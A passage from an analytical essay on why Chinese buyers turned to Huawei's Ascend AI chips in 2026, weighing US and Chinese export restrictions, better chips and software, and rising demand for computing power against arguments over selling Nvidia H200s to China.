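US controls also can't explain why Huawei's orders kept growing after Washington licensed the H200, but they may have lastingly weakened trust in US supply. Xu concedes that Chinese chips are less powerful than imported ones but argues that their supply is guaranteed. A company that had seen Washington halt the H20, allow it again and then permit a stronger chip within eight months might well accept a weaker chip in exchange for guaranteed supply.

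The US controls increased demand for Huawei's chips by shielding them from competition with Nvidia's best, but they also limited how many Huawei could make.

### China's steering

The largest Chinese buyers placed bulk orders with Huawei in the months after officials told them not to buy H200s, but they kept looking for Nvidia chips and later ordered millions of RTX Pro 5500 cards. The restrictions influenced who bought Huawei's chips, since buyers who had simply come to prefer Huawei would have had little reason to keep seeking Nvidia's.

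The effect on how many chips Huawei sold is much harder to detect. If an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, the January instruction came too late to increase Huawei's output in the first half of 2026.

China's resistance to the H200 may not have been necessary to create demand for Huawei's later output either. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips if it could buy them. Even without Chinese restrictions, the US limit that Reuters reported, 75,000 H200s per company, would have held its spending on the chip to about 14 billion yuan. The remaining 86 billion yuan is more than twice what ByteDance planned to spend on Huawei's chips.

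The reported US limits allowed Chinese companies to buy about 750,000 H200s in total, at least 1.25 million fewer than they had ordered. Matching the computing power of those 1.25 million chips would take about 2.5 million Ascend 950PRs, more than three times as many as Huawei planned to ship in 2026.

However, buyers may have ordered more H200s than they needed. If they wanted only 1 million, the shortfall would equal about 500,000 of Huawei's 950PR chips, or two-thirds of its planned shipments. Buyers could also have covered some of the shortfall with chips from Huawei's Chinese rivals or by renting Nvidia chips abroad. Even so, counting ByteDance's earlier plan, Huawei would probably have had enough customers.

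The block could still have raised Huawei's revenue through higher prices. If the 20 percent price increase reported in the spring applied to all 750,000 950PRs, it would add roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion in revenue. Scarce memory and demand unrelated to the block may each explain part of that increase.

Huawei still had too few chips to meet demand after officials began allowing H200s into China in July, but this is weak evidence on whether official steering drove that demand. Nvidia's licensed sales up to late October were at most about 122,000 H200s, equal in computing power to about 240,000 of Huawei's 950PRs. Officials also wanted companies to use the H200s for training, where Huawei had little business to lose.

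China's longer campaign probably affected Huawei's output more than the January instruction did. Khaleej Times reports that in 2025 local governments built computing centres under implicit directives to "buy Chinese". Huawei and SMIC have to decide on production capacity long before they have chips to sell, and assured public customers make that decision less risky. How many extra chips this produced is unknown.

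### Better chips and software

Private technology companies had largely resisted government pressure to buy the 910C, but they wanted the 950PR. Tom's Hardware attributes the demand largely to DeepSeek's V4 model.

V4's release doesn't fully explain the demand for Huawei's chips, because ByteDance's plan and the first reported bulk orders both came before it, although buyers may have known that V4 was coming. The older 910C had also sold out in China by late August. Improvements to the 950PR can't explain that, but better software could have increased demand for both chips.

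Other Chinese suppliers also gained, which suggests a cause that they shared with Huawei. Nine of the 11 that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026, and Huawei took little business from the four other large ones. If Huawei alone had made a major advance, its share among Chinese suppliers should have grown more than it did, unless the chip shortage kept it from taking its rivals' customers.

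Some analysts told ABC News that the Ascend 950 series was roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. The 950PR's specifications are well below the H200's, but it was good enough for many inference tasks, so it was a workable alternative for buyers who could not get an H200.

### Growth in AI use

Rising demand for computing power explains why so many suppliers could sell out at once. It also fits the high price of unofficial H200s and the Chinese government's decision to relax its own block. The demand extended beyond the internet giants. Fortune (2026) reported that in a July survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, 80 percent said their infrastructure spending was over budget, mostly because of AI projects. They expected Chinese chips to rise from 30 to 46 percent of their AI accelerator budgets within a year, according to TrendForce's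 *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*.

But growth alone should have increased Nvidia's sales in China, as it did elsewhere. According to IDC figures in 劉 (2026), *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, suppliers shipped 2.008 million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. Shipments of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, fell 26 percent from a year earlier, while those of other types rose almost 80 percent. The figures imply a total of about 1.9 million a year earlier.

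Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips and all other suppliers together shipped about 640,000 more, so the market grew by only about 5 percent in units. Huawei's shipments rose by between 170,000 and 270,000. Most of the change was a shift from Nvidia to other suppliers, which the restrictions by both governments can explain but growth in AI use cannot.

Suppliers could not deliver everything customers wanted, so demand may have been growing quickly even though shipments grew slowly. IDC expected shipments to rise 19 percent over the full year, which would require about 2.75 million in the second half, 37 percent more than in the first. Huawei's plan to ship most of its 950PRs then fits that forecast.

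Growth in AI use and the limits on Huawei's production thus best explain how many chips Huawei sold. Restrictions by Washington and then Beijing pushed buyers towards Huawei, and improvements in its chips made switching easier. These causes strengthened one another. ByteDance would have had less reason to accept a weaker chip if it had not been so short of computing power, and China's officials could more easily keep out the H200 because Huawei had useful chips to sell.

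### Whether H200 sales slow Huawei

The effect on Huawei is central to the American dispute over selling the H200 to China. David Sacks wanted to sell China older chips but not the best ones. Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, reports that Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei.

Jensen Huang made a related argument to House investigators on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He said restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei a protected market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. He compared this with "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier.

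This policy can work only if China admits the chips, they replace Huawei chips, and the lost sales slow Huawei's development. It failed at the first condition in 2026 because China refused the chips. Four days after Trump announced the sales, Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips" and suggested that China wanted "semiconductor independence", according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

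The replacement premise also looks weak for 2026, because Huawei could sell nearly everything it made. The White House reportedly considered estimates of Huawei's production capacity before approving the sales, according to a letter to Howard Lutnick from the House Select Committee on China (2025). If those estimates implied that Huawei could soon supply the Chinese market alone, they were too high.

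Over several years, H200 sales could still hurt Huawei by taking away customers who would help it improve its chips and software. Chinese officials kept the H200 out even though their own companies were short of computing power, which suggests that they took this danger seriously. They seem to agree with Sacks and Huang about the effect H200 sales would have.

Opponents of the sales can reasonably reply that Chinese officials may have overestimated the threat, and that they can protect Huawei whatever Washington decides. Tom's Hardware has reported on a draft Chinese plan for a $295 billion network of AI data centres that would use 80 percent domestic chips. If China adopts it, the H200 would compete with every other foreign chip for the remaining 20 percent.

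Washington had opened the Chinese market to Nvidia, but Beijing closed it, so Huang's warning about a protected market doesn't fit 2026 well. He could argue that earlier US controls gave Huawei the customers it needed to become good enough for China to refuse Nvidia. He says Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. ByteDance's purchases support his argument, since the company bought almost no Ascend chips until it lost access to the H20.

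Even if Huang is right about that history, selling the H200 now might not reverse its effects. Companies that have moved their code to CANN have less reason to return to Nvidia, and Chinese officials have less reason to let it sell there again once Huawei can meet more of those companies' needs.

### Dependence on American chips

Another argument for sales is that they might give the United States influence over Chinese AI, even if Huawei loses no business. Chinese developers who continue to use Nvidia's chips will write their software for CUDA. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

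Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia for training. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) made this point in July, the same month that Chinese officials began to allow in H200s for training. China's refusal of H200s also suggests that the dependence is real, since officials would otherwise have little reason to fear it.

DeepSeek trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips but still helped Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, run the model, which shows how limited the influence gained from selling chips can be. At Davos, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, questioned the broader idea that selling chips abroad spreads American influence, Analytics India Magazine reported.

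Using this influence without losing it is also hard. The H20 halt showed how much Chinese companies needed American chips, but it also gave ByteDance a reason to turn to Huawei. Supporters of sales could reply that the United States should supply older chips steadily and never threaten to cut them off. That might preserve Nvidia's position for longer, but it would give up most of the leverage that China's dependence was supposed to provide.

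### Computing power and military use

Amodei called selling the H200 to China "a big mistake" in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In a statement Anthropic published in July, he argued that China can make only a limited number of chips and that AI models tend to improve with more computing power, so China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. His main fear is that an authoritarian government with better models could gain lasting military superiority or use them to repress its own people.

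Amodei and Huang both have a commercial interest in the outcome, because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and Nvidia wants to sell to them. Their premises can be checked regardless of their motives.

Huawei's small output supports Amodei's argument about quantity. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, the 750,000 H200s that the United States reportedly allowed would have added about 85 percent to the computing power Huawei supplied. Huawei was selling almost all its chips anyway, so most of this would have been extra computing power for China.

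On balance, the episode supports Amodei's premise that the chips are valuable, though it also shows that China's government did not value them above everything else. Chinese companies tried to buy enormous numbers of H200s, and officials relaxed the block when the shortage became severe. The government's refusal seems to challenge the premise, but officials may have accepted slower progress now in return for a stronger chip industry later. Refusing may also have hurt them less than it appeared to, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad until the US rule of November 2026.

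It is less clear how much a chip advantage improves models. Moonshot's K3 came very close to the leading American models even though Chinese companies had far less computing power. Amodei attributes part of such progress to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He argues that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but not past them. If so, chip controls would preserve an American lead but not make it large, and they would work better alongside the action he also wants against distillation and smuggling.

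Senator Elizabeth Warren focuses on military use. According to Hendrix, she told the Senate hearing that she had not met any American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Few supporters of H200 sales would want that either, but they disagree with her about whether a commercial sale leads to military use, which the US licence conditions forbid.

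The refusal provides little evidence on this point. China's January plan would have kept the H200 out of its armed forces, probably because officials distrusted American hardware. That makes the military less likely to run its systems on H200s, but it doesn't remove the risk, because a company could train a model on H200s and give it to the armed forces to run on Huawei's chips. Amodei worries about a case of this kind, in which developers train a model in secret and give it only to the military or the security services. Licence checks on who holds the chips could not easily prevent such a transfer, because a model can be copied and moved without the chips.
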